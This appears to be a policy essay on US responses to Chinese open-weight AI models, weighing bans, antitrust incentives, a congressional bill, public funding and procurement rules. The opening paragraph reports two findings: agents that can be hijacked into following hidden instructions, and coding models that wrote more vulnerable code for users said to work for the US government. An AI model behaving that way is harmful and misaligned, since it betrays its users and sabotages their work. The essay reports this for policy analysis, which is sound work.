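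Chinese models also raise separate security concerns. In 2025, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked (made to follow a stranger's hidden instructions) as agents built on American ones. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss matched or beat every DeepSeek model on this test, as the Manhattan Institute notes, so the weakness came from how DeepSeek trained its models, not from publishing the weights. In June 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen found that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. That result is disturbing, but it doesn't show that anyone planned it, and the Manhattan Institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state.

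Uren finds the committees' account of hidden risks "a bit handwavy", because any model might have faults that tests miss. He prefers DoorDash's practice of treating all model output as untrusted and checking the model's files with cryptographic hashes. Those precautions protect a company from an unreliable model from any country, but they wouldn't help if the supply of new models stopped.

The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi won't build on an American technology that officials can switch off, and will instead use what is available, which increasingly comes from China. If Beijing also limits foreign access, as it has considered doing, a competitive American open model might be the only one that neither government controls. That would be true only if Washington left American open models alone.

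### Who would control the strongest systems

People, including the committees, worry about dependence on a few American companies for similar reasons. In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee recognised that companies might want "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers".

One argument against restricting release is that it would concentrate power. Only a handful of companies and governments can pay to train the strongest models. Everyone else has to download a model or ask an owner for access. If the law forbids publication, everyone has to ask, and the owners decide the price and which uses to refuse. A government that wants to silence a newspaper or cripple a political movement would then need to pressure only a few companies. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban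 them* calls this a concentration of judgment as well as profit. Foundation Capital invests in start-ups that want cheap models, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives.

Refusals can do damage even without malice, as when safeguards with no political purpose blocked Hugging Face's investigators. A licensing office adds another party that can refuse, and its officials might use safety as an excuse to delay a model that answers questions about the government too frankly.

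But publishing weights does not distribute the other things that make an AI developer powerful, such as computing power. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. If two organisations hold the same weights but one has 16 times as many processors, it can run 16 times as many agents, and so search 16 times as many programs for flaws or carry out 16 times as many experiments.

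Training data often stays private, as with K3, so people who download a model can adapt it but can't repeat its training with improvements. The laboratories with the strongest closed models can also download the open ones, so they always have models at least as good as everyone else's. If one of them uses its private models to speed up its research, an older open model will do little to restrain it. Open weights protect people against high prices and arbitrary refusals much better than they protect a country against a laboratory or state that is pulling ahead.

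Wide access also empowers people who do harm. Groups able to make a dangerous virus don't keep one another in check the way competing suppliers keep prices down, so each additional group adds to the danger. The effect on hacking is mixed, since the same model can also repair code. Repressive governments gain as well. A police ministry can sort millions of private messages by running a downloaded model on its own machines, where no company can refuse or even notice.

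The power argument is therefore a good argument against restricting models that are useful and not especially dangerous, which most models are. For models above a dangerous level of ability, it must be weighed against the harm that wide access would do. In those cases it is better as an argument about who should enforce the limit. Testers should be independent of the big laboratories, use published criteria and allow appeals, so that the developer's rivals and politicians have as little discretion as possible over restrictions.

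### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

Some proposals aim for both more open models and safer ones. The Manhattan Institute's proposal builds on a request from the leading laboratories, which want Congress to protect them from antitrust claims when they work together against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Institute would grant this protection only to laboratories that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

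The schedule matters because American open releases have been irregular. A company choosing a model to build on wants to know that a successor will come, and it currently has more reason to expect one from Chinese developers than from American ones.

It is hard to choose which models to release, because they have to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to give away the laboratory's secrets. The Manhattan Institute believes that some models meet all three conditions but admits the range may be narrow. Estimates of how far the best open models trail closed ones suggest how narrow it is. If the gap is four to seven months, a closed model that a laboratory publishes after a year will already be worse than free competitors. One that it publishes after three months will be better, but will also cost the laboratory sales and give attackers something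 new. Releasing a model at about the time open rivals catch up would add little risk, since criminals could use the rivals instead, and would give American companies a domestic supplier.

Laboratories would join only if the antitrust protection was worth more to them than the sales they lost by releasing a model openly. If an open release costs a company $200 million in business and the freedom to cooperate is worth $50 million, the company will stay out. The terms would also have to cover failed evaluations. If a laboratory kept its protection after a model failed, it could benefit without publishing anything, and so would have a reason to submit a model that was bound to fail. One remedy is to require laboratories to release a weaker model in place of any that fails.

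Inviting the biggest competitors to cooperate is also dangerous, because talks about distillation could drift into agreements about prices or release dates. Congress could limit the protection to named subjects and require a record of every meeting.

### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

A bill already before Congress, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, takes a simpler approach. It would promote the adoption of qualifying American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Congress advanced the bill on 1 September 2026, according to Global Times and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). It is not yet law and, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse unless Congress passes it by 3 January.

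Global Times accuses the bill of a double standard because it warns about foreign models while promoting American ones. The criticism is self-interested but partly right. A warning based on nationality would cover a harmless Chinese translation model but not an American model that was good at hacking. The bill would do more for safety if it promoted only models that passed tests on altered copies. The announcements could then report the results of the same tests for every widely used model, whatever its origin.

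### Public money and procurement

The House committees want the government to help build the alternative. Mint reports that their "national American open-weight initiative" would combine public computing power, shared evaluation facilities, and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Such access amounts to distillation with permission, so the closed laboratories would have to agree to it or Congress would have to compel them.

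Computing for such a project is less expensive than it sounds. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At the earlier price of $2 an hour for a processor that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one such run costs:

> 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $28 million

Failed experiments, data and salaries might raise the cost tenfold, from about $28 million to about $280 million. That is a small fraction of the $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. But a single model would be out of date within a year, so the state would have to keep paying for new ones or stop and waste its initial spending.

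Public funding also answers the innovation objection better than an exemption does, because the funder can require safety work without bankrupting the developer. A grant could cover filtering out dangerous biology, outside tests and a staged release. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants to make safer American open models a national priority for similar reasons. Such models would help businesses that want a dependable model, but criminals could still download a dangerous one.

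Procurement standards do less harm to innovation and competition. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' 12 recommendations include a standard for where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product. Yeni Şafak adds that the recommendations would also stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on Chinese models. A government can apply such terms only to its suppliers, so volunteers and researchers would be unaffected. But small suppliers would face the same paperwork as large ones, and if the standard required an expensive certificate, large companies would win most of the contracts. Letting suppliers reuse a test that the government had already run on the underlying model would solve most of this problem.

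All of these policies have beneficiaries who lobby for them. Chipmakers would sell processors to the public computing programmes. CNAS (2026), a Washington security institute, observes that Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang dismissed concerns about Chinese models, and that the industry letter of July never mentions China. The closed laboratories would gain from antitrust protection and tighter rules on distillation. The Business Software Alliance represents companies that buy models to put in their own products, and Dille reports that it is defending access to open weights on grounds of cost. CNAS favours gathering better evidence about Chinese models over banning or ignoring them, but it also wants direct action to weaken their developers.

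Fear of falling behind China also helps all of these groups. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many claims about China's AI advantages mistake ambitions for achievements or generalise from a few examples. Chinese models' large share of OpenRouter's tokens could easily be misread in this way. It is good evidence that price-conscious developers like these models, but not that American industry needs them. Before Congress pays for an alternative to Chinese models or bans them, it could require federal contractors to report which models they use, for what, and what replacing them would cost.
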